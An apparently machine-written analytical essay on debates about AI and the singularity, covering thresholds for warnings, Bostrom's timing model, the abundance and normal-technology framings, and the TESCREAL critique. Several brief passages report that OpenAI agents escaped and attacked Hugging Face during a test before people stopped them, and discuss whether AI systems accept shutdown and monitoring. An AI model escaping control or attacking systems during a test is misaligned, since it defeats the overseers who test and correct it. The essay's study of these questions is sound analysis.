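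Suppose a warning about AI leads governments to delay some projects, at a cost of $1 trillion, and could prevent an economic disaster costing $100 trillion. If the warning is certain to work, it is worth giving when the probability of disaster is above 1%. If it has a one-in-five chance of working, the threshold is 5%. The loss from extinction would be far larger. Eight billion lives valued at only $1 million each come to $8,000 trillion. The cost of delay could also be larger. In the extreme case from the discussion of enhancement, a year's delay leads to 55 million deaths that AI would have prevented, a loss of $55 trillion at the same value per life.

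| | C | L | Threshold if the warning is sure to work | Threshold if it works one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic disaster** | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | 1% | 5% |
| **Extinction, cheap delay** | $1 trillion | $8,000 trillion | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| **Extinction, costly delay** | $55 trillion | $8,000 trillion | 0.7% | 3.4% |

If little would be lost by delaying AI, even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction justifies a warning. If much would be lost and the delay probably won't work, a 10% chance justifies a warning but a 3% chance does not. People who disagree about warnings may therefore roughly agree on the danger but disagree about how much would be lost by delaying. Fisher and Severini also raise the possibility that belief in transformative AI encourages people to race to build it. If a warning made the danger worse, q would be negative and no probability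 of extinction would justify giving it.

### Unreliable probabilities and tiny ones

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can count past car accidents and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, but there are no past cases or tested theory of extinction by AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. A good record on ordinary forecasts doesn't help much, because the usual scores hardly penalise errors about rare events. Under the standard Brier score, a forecaster who says 1% when the true chance is one in 10,000 loses about 0.0001 points on average, although the estimate is a hundred times too high. One who says 60% when the true chance is 50% loses a hundred times as much.

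They are right that no government should let its policy depend on whether the risk is 2% or 8%. They recommend measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, such as better defences against cyberattacks. But governments still have to judge the risk, because rejecting a costlier measure implies that the risk is too low to justify it. A rough estimate may be enough when even a very small risk would justify the measure. The objection to relying on such estimates is much stronger for measures that only a risk of a few per cent would justify, such as a costly delay.

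The opposite worry is that the rule requires too little evidence. If L includes every person who might ever live, it becomes so large that a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction could justify almost any sacrifice. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger demands a man's wallet and promises an astronomical reward that the man can't quite rule out.

When the probabilities are this small, nobody can tell whether a policy raises or lowers the risk of existential catastrophe. A world authority strong enough to stop all AI research might prevent extinction, or it might become a permanent tyranny, which is also an existential catastrophe. This is a decisive objection to justifying drastic measures by a tiny chance of catastrophe. It doesn't apply to Hubinger, who thinks the chance is above 10%, or to Yudkowsky, who thinks death is close to certain if companies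 go ahead. It also doesn't apply to the table above, which counts only people now alive.

### Why a successful warning looks false

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. NASA scientists have since simulated a world that kept using more CFCs each year, and in it two-thirds of the ozone is gone by 2065. Someone who looked only at the actual outcome might wrongly think that the chemists had exaggerated.

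The Y2K bug is a less clear case. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax. Programmers replied that little went wrong because they had fixed the programs. But Italy and other countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures, which suggests some of the money was wasted.

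When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have been false, or it may have been true and people acted on it. People can tell which only if they have independent evidence of what would have happened had they not acted. Atmospheric chemistry provides that evidence for ozone depletion, but nobody has anything comparable for superintelligence. Extinction warnings are even harder to judge, because no one would survive to confirm a true warning that everyone had ignored. Every extinction warning that people can look back on will therefore seem to have been false.

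This protects bad warnings as well as good ones, since someone who predicts disaster can take credit for every year in which it doesn't happen. Those who warn about AI could guard against this by saying in advance what evidence would count against their warnings. For example, they could name a level of capability at which they expect developers to lose control of their systems, and lower their estimates of the risk if systems pass that level and still accept correction and shutdown when nobody appears to be watching.

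## Two rival framings: abundance and normal technology

Whether developers should slow down in response to a warning about AI depends partly on what people would lose from the delay. The abundance framing emphasizes that loss and presents advanced AI chiefly as the way to end disease, scarcity and death. The normal-technology framing presents AI as a powerful but ordinary technology that spreads slowly and stays under human control.

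### The case for abundance

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, makes an argument with three main premises:

1. Technology is the only lasting source of economic growth, and everything good depends on growth.
2. Intelligence drives technology, and AI will greatly increase the supply of it.
3. Free markets pass nearly all the gains on to the public.

He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He supports the third premise with Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value. That figure is an average over past inventions and leaves out harm to bystanders. He supports the first premise with a list of problems that technology has solved, such as hunger, darkness and pandemics. The list omits problems that technology caused, such as those from CFCs. That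 example partly supports him, since chemists found substitutes, but companies switched because governments made them. He also names "existential risk" as part of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, which attacks the people who give warnings but doesn't answer their arguments.

Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. The answer to the first question is now yes, since Yudkowsky and Soares have called for a global ban that would cover research into better algorithms. The second question is harder for Andreessen, because if people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, then those who hurry it are also responsible for the deaths it causes.

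*The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) is less combative. Altman writes that humanity is "past the event horizon" but describes smooth progress in which each wonder soon becomes routine. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and thinks that with good governance people could then, in theory, have anything else. He predicted that systems capable of novel insights would probably arrive in 2026, and the year's results in mathematics support that prediction. In another post he suggested that ten gigawatts of computing might let AI find a cure for cancer, or tutor every student on Earth. He offers no evidence that a shortage of computers is delaying a cure, and his company needs investors to pay for the computers.

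*The Gentle Singularity* also warns that whole classes of jobs will disappear and that developers still have to solve the alignment problem of reliably getting AI to do what people really want over the long term. Everything else Altman promises depends on solving that problem. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz (2025) complains that Altman is trying to convince readers everything will be fine when by default it won't be. The complaint is fair as a point about framing, because Altman mentions the danger only after many paragraphs of benefits.

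### One author, both framings

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a hopeful essay called *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 (the sceptical account of Kurzweil quoted earlier has the same title). He followed it with *The Adolescence of Technology* in 2026. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares the two in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). In both essays, Amodei expects AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center", perhaps as early as late 2026. The first essay focuses on compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade, and the second on misaligned AI, misuse, concentration of power, lost jobs and unforeseen dangers.

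Amodei therefore changed his framing but not his forecast. He is an ally of neither Andreessen, as the first essay alone might suggest, nor Yudkowsky, as the second alone might suggest. In the second essay he criticises "doomers" and distrusts the theory of instrumental convergence, because he has often seen neat arguments about AI turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that Amodei should give specific reasons to think this argument is wrong, and also objects that Amodei treats pressing ahead as the only option.

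By September 2026 Amodei had shifted his position on that point too. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

### The cost of delay

Andreessen asserts that delay kills, but he doesn't say how much risk that would justify. Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He notes that about 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive is on course to die too.

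He assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, which is roughly world life expectancy (73) minus the median age (just over 30). He also assumes that a friendly superintelligence would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases the expected years of people now alive when

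(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40  
x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97.1%

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the break-even risk would be 33.3%.

This calculation compares launching now with never launching, but people could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while 2.5% of people die each year. Launching now gives each person a 50% chance of the long life. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 45%, which gives each person a 97.5% × 55%, or 53.6%, chance, so they should wait. If the risk has fallen to 10%, launching gives a 90% chance and waiting a year gives 97.5% × 91%, or 88.7%, so they should launch.

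In Bostrom's basic model, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the death rate before the launch (1/40 a year), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The table applies the formula to four speeds of safety research.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
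|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 69% | None |
| **10%** | 19% | 9.4 years |
| **50%** | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| **90%** | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

One of Bostrom's published waiting times is wrong. He gives 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives about 31.

A more important problem is that, for short delays, Bostrom's model makes waiting look about three times as deadly as it is. It assumes that one person in forty dies each year because people have an average of 40 years left, but most people die old. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. With that rate, waiting a year in the second example gives 99.2% × 91%, or 90.3%, which is better than launching. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the level of risk at which people should launch drops from 19% to about 6%.

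### Testing the premises

The 97% figure is based on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before. For them, his formula gives a break-even risk of about 44% for launching now rather than never. If life after superintelligence were also twice as good, the figure would rise to 72%.

Many people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, and Bostrom allows for this caution. With the mild risk aversion he takes from health economics, and no discounting, the break-even risk of death falls only to 93%. If the value of a life grew with the square root of its length, it would be 83%. It would fall much further for a young person who saw little value in living past 70. Bostrom rejects that attitude, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than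 two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it doesn't show that they would risk their lives for another thousand years.

The most important omission is future generations. Suppose that without superintelligence humanity would survive for another 10,000 years, with 130 million people born each year and living for 73 years each. If their years count equally with those of people now alive, the break-even risk falls from 97% to about 10%. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, it falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume that superintelligence would do nothing for later generations, which is too pessimistic. But later generations would lose little if it arrived a century late, whereas extinction would prevent them from being born. Bostrom himself argued in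 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered, but is exploring its implications because it may be part of a better one. A critic there objects that the same reasoning would have justified every earlier generation in staking everything on a faint hope of immortality. That goes too far, since the gamble needs about a 3% chance of success, and no alchemist's elixir had one. Another objection is that people care about their children and the survival of humanity as well as their own lifespans. Häggström adds that a step this momentous would need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Calculating expected lifespans cannot settle the question of consent, just as a patient may refuse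 an operation that would probably help.

The case for waiting also rests on a weak premise, that delay makes AI safer. Nobody has measured how fast the risk falls, and if it doesn't fall at all, waiting usually just leads to more deaths. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest once developers can test the actual system, so he suggests moving quickly to AGI and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but denies that his models support any particular policy. One difficulty with the plan is that agents can escape during a test, before any deployment, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. A pause could also backfire if secret projects continued, or if companies stockpiled chips and progress jumped when the pause ended.

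### AI as normal technology

Altman has not always described AGI as a break with the past. In February 2025 he called it, in one sense, "just another tool", although in another sense he found it hard not to say that this time was different. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, defend the first description. They mean "normal" as an account of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it. Their argument has three main premises:

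1. Invention, application and adoption happen at different speeds, and the slow stages determine when AI changes society.
2. The danger depends less on how intelligent AI systems are than on how much power people give them, and people can keep control.
3. Making society resilient is a better policy than trying to prevent superintelligence.

A slide presentation by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the first premise with programming. Language models are the invention, and a code editor built around one is a product. Early adoption is individuals using the editor to make simple apps, and adaptation comes later, when people reorganise what they do around it. Electricity followed this pattern. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their buildings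 and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind capability in fields where mistakes are dangerous. They also distrust benchmarks, because passing a bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can control an AI system without outthinking it. A company can audit the system, monitor what it does, limit what it can reach and keep the ability to shut it off, as engineers do with other hazardous equipment. The incidents of 2026 are mixed evidence for this view, since OpenAI's agents escaped but people stopped them. The argument's larger weakness is that companies may not use the controls available to them. Checking an AI system's work takes time and money, so a company whose competitors check less has a reason to give its own systems more power than is safe.

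The third premise is about what to do when experts disagree so deeply. According to the summary in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic measures against superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. For instance, allowing only a few approved companies to build advanced AI would concentrate power in those companies. The defences against cyberattacks that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help whichever forecast is right, but perhaps not enough against an attacker far more capable than the defenders.

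An Aalborg University course page tells students that Denmark can mostly adapt its existing regulations if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if it is not. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and job losses, so a legislator who opposes those laws can't cite it for support.

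### Their replies to critics

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to critics who often take "normal" to mean minor that the word covers even electricity and the internet, so someone who expects AI to transform the economy does not yet disagree with them. Kapoor was still defending the comparison in January 2026, at an event announced in Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026). The broad definition avoids a misunderstanding but also makes the thesis harder to refute. *AI is Not Normal Technology* concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right about the job market of 2035, but argues that "normal" is a poor word for a technology that might change what it means to be human more than any earlier one.

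Others point out that change that starts gradually may not stay gradual. In a May 2025 post, *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that no capability threshold will lead to sudden effects. However capable a new system was, a hospital would still have to test it, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. This argument is more convincing for hospitals than for AI companies, where an intelligence explosion would begin.

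### Adoption, output and revenue in 2026

According to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach 80% in just under ten years. If it follows an S-curve, as adoption usually does, it will take about seven. Either would be faster than the electrification of factories, but much too slow to fit predictions that AI will transform the whole economy by 2030. The share includes firms that use AI for only a few tasks, so it is a poor measure of how much work has changed.

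The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap within programming, where AI is most advanced. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. This may be because writing code is only part of producing software. If coding took about 36% of the work and became 2.8 times as fast, while design, testing and review stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. The flat downloads suggest that people also have limited use for new software. Both results fit the claim that application and adoption limit the benefits of invention.

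OpenAI's revenue has grown much faster than the number of firms using AI, which rose by about a fifth in eight months. Its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026). By August 2026 it was above $40 billion, according to *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (The Business Times). Much of the increase probably comes from consumers and from existing business customers who are spending more. This growth is evidence against the idea that AI is a fad, but it is weaker evidence of abundance, because revenue measures what customers pay and not what they gain. $40 billion is also only a little over 0.1% of what the American economy produces in a year.

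AI has also improved at mathematics and programming faster than people might expect from a slow-diffusion account. This doesn't strictly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue mainly that application and adoption will be delayed. But it makes their second premise more important, since people now have to control much more capable systems than those of April 2025.

### What would count against each framing

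Andreessen measures abundance by falling prices and imagines physical goods becoming as cheap as pencils, so his framing can be tested. If AI did most scientific research for five or ten years, but food, housing and medical care became no cheaper and new treatments reached patients no sooner, that would be strong evidence against his second premise. He could blame regulation, so a fair test would compare countries with strict and loose rules. If a disaster happened that slower development would have prevented, it would count against his claim that slowing down can only cause deaths.

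The normal-technology framing would be hard to defend if, within a few years, most large companies let AI make important decisions without human checks, or if productivity grew several times faster than usual for several years. It would also fail if developers lost control of a system and ordinary security measures could not stop it. Slow adoption over the next few years would support the premise that AI spreads gradually, but it would be little evidence that ordinary security measures can keep AI under control, because a developer can lose control of a system before selling it.

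## The charge that singularity belief is a religion or an ideology

Some critics think people's hopes and fears about a singularity have little to do with evidence. They say the belief is religious in form, even though many believers are atheists. Gebru and Torres make a logically independent charge, that the belief belongs to an ideology with roots in eugenics and that this ideology is why companies are trying to build AGI.

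### The religious comparison

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the American scholar of religion Robert Geraci compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers thought evil ruled the world, and they expected God to replace that world soon with a new one, where the faithful would live in perfect bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the enemy is the human body, which forgets, ages and dies. They expect intelligent machines to free people from it, and mind to eventually fill the universe. Geraci thinks these promises also helped researchers win prestige and funding.

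| | Christian apocalypse | Singularity belief |
|---|---|---|
| **The break with the past** | God ends the present age | Superhuman AI ends the human era |
| **New bodies** | The dead rise in bodies that cannot decay | People enhance their bodies or upload their minds |
| **Salvation or doom** | God judges each person | Nearly everyone gains, or everyone dies |
| **The cause** | God | Engineers and their machines |
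| **Signs along the way** | Believers interpret wars and disasters | Researchers measure what AI can do |

Singularity belief closely resembles religion in its expectation of a break in history and new bodies. The resemblance is weaker for doom, because an AI that killed everyone would not spare the people who had warned about it. Singularity belief also has no god, although Kurzweil has answered "not yet" when asked whether God exists.

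Defenders often add that singularity predictions have dates and so can fail, but religious predictions sometimes have dates too. Followers of the American preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he did not, some decided that the date was right but the event had taken place in heaven. Kurzweil did something milder when he interpreted his predictions for 2009 loosely enough to count them as correct. A more important difference is that anyone can check in 2026 how close AI has come to Kurzweil's standard for 2029, whereas nobody could check Miller's prediction before its date.

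Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has looked for religious ideas in what people write online. She studied social media users who call themselves "blessed by the algorithm" when a platform shows their work to more people. She also studied Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In it, a future AI torments everyone who knew it might exist but did not help to build it. Singler compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they have so much to lose if he exists and they ignore him. The two are similar, but Yudkowsky deleted the post and rejects its reasoning, so it is poor evidence of what the website's users believe.

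Some people may go further and worship AI. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, expects that some will believe they can speak to God through the machine. The media scholar Michael Latzer describes a "techno-religious re-enchantment of society". If they are right, AI will change religion, but that is no reason to doubt engineers' forecasts.

James Hughes, the left-wing transhumanist, made the comparison more useful in a 2008 essay on millennialism, the expectation of a coming perfect age. Some Christians believe the world will get worse until Christ returns to fix it, while others believe people must first build his kingdom themselves. Hughes found similar attitudes towards technology. He did not conclude that the dangers of technology were imaginary, but he warned of three habits: assuming the outcome will be entirely good or entirely bad, treating it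 as inevitable, and expecting a small group to save everyone.

Readers can look for these habits in a writer without deciding whether the writer is religious. Sutton's argument that AI will inevitably succeed humanity shows the second. In a 2023 conversation with Torres published by Truthdig, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru finds the third in AI companies whose founders say they must build AGI to save humanity from a worse one. Some technology leaders also use religious language openly. Schwarz's *Conjuring the End* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* article in which the investor Peter Thiel praised *apokálypsis*, the Greek word for unveiling.

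### Origins and truth

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging whether a claim is true by its origin. Farrell compares AI's promoters to the alchemists who took Emperor Rudolf II's money to look for the Philosopher's Stone, which was supposed to make gold and prolong life. Rudolf also employed Johannes Kepler, who looked for mathematical order in the planets partly because he believed God was a geometer. Kepler's laws of planetary motion are accurate whether or not he was right about God. The alchemists were wrong about the stone because no such substance exists, not because they wished to live forever.

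The origins of a belief matter when they show that someone would have held it whether or not it was true. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and an engineer tells you that it will. If engineers say this 90% of the time when it is true and 10% of the time when it is false, your estimate should rise to 90%. If the hope of living forever makes them say it 60% of the time even when it is false, your estimate should rise only to 60%. So the comparison to religion is a reason to give less weight to a believer's word, but not to a test result that a sceptic could reproduce.

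Armstrong and Sotala found no tendency for people to predict that human-level AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, so the suspicion that such predictions are wishful thinking has little support. The suspicion is more reasonable for Kurzweil's hopes of escaping death and recovering his father, because he has strong personal reasons to believe in them and much less evidence.

### The TESCREAL thesis

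Gebru and Torres set out their charge in a paper that the journal *First Monday* published in April 2024. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists want posthumans to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists are the community that grew up around LessWrong. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to look for the ways of doing the most good, and longtermists give great weight to how present actions affect the far future. The argument has five steps:

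1. The seven movements share people and ideas.
2. They descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and its discriminatory attitudes persist in them.
3. They drive the race to build AGI.
4. The race harms marginalised people and concentrates power, while talk of safety helps companies to avoid responsibility.
5. Researchers should therefore build systems for defined tasks, which they can test.

The conclusion doesn't depend on every step of the argument. If general-purpose systems can't be tested properly, that is a reason not to build them, whatever their builders believe.

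### Shared members, shared creed

The evidence of overlap is strong. Torres gives the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and helped found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, is both a transhumanist and a cosmist. Gebru says she and Torres invented the acronym partly because listing such connections for each person kept them from getting to the point.

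Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both think that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity should spread across the stars. But Brennan compares these shared assumptions to the belief in elections and equal laws that Republicans and Democrats have in common. A medieval peasant would need to know about that belief to follow American politics, but he could not predict from it how anyone votes. Brennan adds that some effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism, and that Torres often writes as if anyone who held one of the seven views held them all.

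Torres answers that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, and doomers have much the same vision of the future and differ mainly about the odds that AGI will kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres as calling the accelerationist and effective altruist visions "more or less identical". This may be true of the distant future, but a disagreement about the odds can matter more than a shared vision. Andreessen wants to speed up the technology that Yudkowsky wants to ban, although the TESCREAL label covers both men. Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList".

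James Hughes and Eli Sennesh went further than Brennan in a 2023 essay that called the attack on TESCREAL a conspiracy theory. They thought the attack joined separate movements by loose association and ignored a left-wing tradition of hope for technology. That tradition includes 1920s writing by the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who imagined growing babies outside the womb, and the Marxist scientist J. D. Bernal, who imagined space colonies and mechanical bodies. But "conspiracy theory" is unfair to Gebru and Torres's later paper, which relies mostly on what people in these movements have said in public. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres also acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not share these views.

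### The eugenics charge

Gebru and Torres divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, whose followers wanted people with traits they valued to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer or none. The second followed the development of genetic engineering, which raised the possibility of changing traits within a single generation. Gebru and Torres count transhumanism as part of the second wave and link it to the first through Julian Huxley. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a popular guide to their thesis, outlines this history. According to the accompanying data, Huxley developed transhumanism while he was president of the British Eugenics Society, from 1959 to 1962. His essay on transhumanism actually came out in 1957, but he had become a vice-president of the society in 1937, so the link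 is genuine.

That link doesn't show that transhumanism is wrong. Galton also developed the statistical ideas of correlation and regression, and DAIR's own reading list includes an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Medical researchers use correlation and regression every day without endorsing Galton's views on who should have children.

Much also depends on the definition of eugenics. Torres says it is uncontroversial that transhumanism is a form of "liberal eugenics", which leaves the choice to individuals. Defined broadly as any attempt to influence heritable traits, eugenics includes genetic testing by couples who want to avoid having a child with Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills in early childhood. Few people object to such testing, so the broad label does not show that a practice is wrong. Most modern transhumanists reject eugenics in the narrower sense of state coercion.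 Torres also argues that a liberal programme would restrict freedom in practice. This objection is serious because parents could come under heavy pressure to choose what others choose, but it requires evidence about present policies, not about Huxley. It also does not apply to an adult who wants to upload, because uploading does not change anyone's genes.

The better evidence concerns attitudes that have persisted. Globaia lists several of the paper's examples:

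- In 1996, leading figures on the extropian email list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom, then a student, wrote one such message. He apologised for it in 2023 and said it had never represented his views.
- Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk included "dysgenic pressures", the worry that less intelligent people have more children. In the same passage, however, he said that evolution is probably too slow for this to matter.
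- Prominent rationalists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and IQ.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people in which an IQ of 100 cost them points, and they could gain points only above 120.

The messages and the citations support the charge of racism against particular people. The scoring system supports a different charge, that some effective altruists overvalue a narrow kind of ability. Only about one person in eleven has an IQ above 120, so a movement that used such scores would tend to ignore most of the people its decisions affect. Neither kind of evidence shows that most members of the seven movements hold racist views.

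*Whose Safety?* (2026) extends the charge to AI safety research. Drawing on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, it argues that the humanity these movements hope to save does not really include Black and other marginalised people. That could be true even of researchers who have no racist beliefs, if they choose which dangers to study without consulting the people AI already harms. But an AI that killed everyone would kill marginalised people too, so they have reason to want research into preventing it.

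### The far future against the present

Torres thinks longtermism is dangerous because its calculations can make any present harm look small. Bostrom has estimated that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ future people, most of them digital. If each of them counts as much as a person alive now, then raising the chance of that future by one part in 10⁴⁸ is worth more than saving all eight billion people on Earth. Torres left the longtermist movement partly because of reading about utopian movements that became violent. People who believe that paradise is within reach and that the end justifies the means may be willing to do terrible things to get there.

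Brennan replies that longtermists treat such cases of Pascal's mugging as paradoxes to solve and rarely act on them. He adds that people who worry about AI usually think the danger is substantial. Large effective altruist funders divide their money between people alive now and future generations. Brennan thinks the real dispute is about facts. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a thousand for climate change and one in ten for AI. A longtermist who thought the AI figure should be one in a million would worry more about climate change.

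This is a good answer to the claim that longtermists neglect the climate because they do not care about people. But Brennan also admits that longtermists have no principled point at which to stop following their arguments to extreme conclusions. They rely on common sense instead, and a few of them will have less of it than the rest. Critics therefore have reason to worry about the theory, even though they have shown little extreme conduct by people who accept it.

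### Did the ideology start the race?

People in these movements helped start the leading AI companies. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky has spent two decades warning that AGI could be fatal, so his influence seems to have hastened what he feared. In *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, Torres dates the movement's great influence in Silicon Valley from about 2015, the year Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI.

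The science writer Adam Becker describes much the same beliefs in *More Everything Forever* (2025), but calls them "the ideology of technological salvation". According to Farrell's review, its followers think that once people have aligned AI and avoided an apocalypse, technology will solve everything else. Becker objects that this leads them to ignore physical limits and avoid difficult political choices. His term is easier to understand than TESCREAL and doesn't imply that every effective altruist is a cosmist.

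Farrell, a political scientist, thinks such beliefs might have been useful. He cites the sociologist Max Weber's argument that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work and save, which provided capital for the modern economy. Farrell suggests that the hope of defeating death may similarly have persuaded people to fund AI models that otherwise looked too speculative, though he does not claim to know whether it did.

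Weber also thought that capitalism, once established, no longer needed religious support, and the same may now be true of AI. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue has a commercial reason to build a better model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did not come out of the Bay Area movements, builds similar systems, and Brennan points out that many people working on AI have never heard of these ideologies. Gebru and Torres are probably right that the ideology helped start the AI race, but it explains less of the race in 2026, and most of the spending would probably continue even if the executives gave up transhumanism.

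In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) thinks the beliefs still matter a great deal. She argues that officials dismiss them as too strange to discuss, and so fail to notice that "the kooks are now in power". One of her examples is SpaceX, which raised money from the public in June 2026 partly on the claim that the industry was close to AGI. The example shows that the claim is commercially important, but not whether the company's managers believe it, because they would make the same claim either way.

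Maréchal calls the movement "the cult of AI" and says its members expect a sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful being. Some people do hope for something like that. But OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which requires neither sentience nor omniscience. "Cult" also usually implies that leaders isolate and control their followers. Brennan has written elsewhere about a few small groups on the edges of the rationalist community that did become like this, including the Zizians, some of whom prosecutors have charged with murder. But the word poorly describes an industry whose employees often resign, start rival companies and criticise their former employers in public.

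### Harm and the case for defined tasks

Gebru and Torres think an "everything system" is unsafe by design. Engineers can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but nobody can list every use of a system meant for all purposes. Developers can still usefully test it for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons, but these tests cover only dangers that someone has thought of, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

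Gebru's best-known earlier research supports the case for building AI for defined tasks. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Because the programs had a single task, the researchers could measure the bias precisely, and the companies later reduced it. However, narrow systems like these can also harm marginalised people, so abandoning AGI would not end that harm.

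Much of the other harm described in the TESCREAL paper is similarly limited as evidence against AGI. Gebru describes Kenyan workers who filtered disturbing text for ChatGPT, one of whom said he lost his family as a result of five months of this work. That is a strong reason to pay and protect such workers better. But social media companies have employed people to review violent material for years without trying to build AGI. The charge of wasting resources is more specific to AGI, because companies use so much data and electricity in the hope that one very large model will do everything.

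Gebru also objects that warnings of extinction let companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while they ignore the damage they do now. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that the concerns of Gebru and other critics were less existentially serious than his own. Hinton's comparison is reasonable if he is right about extinction, but it doesn't excuse companies from addressing the harm they already cause.

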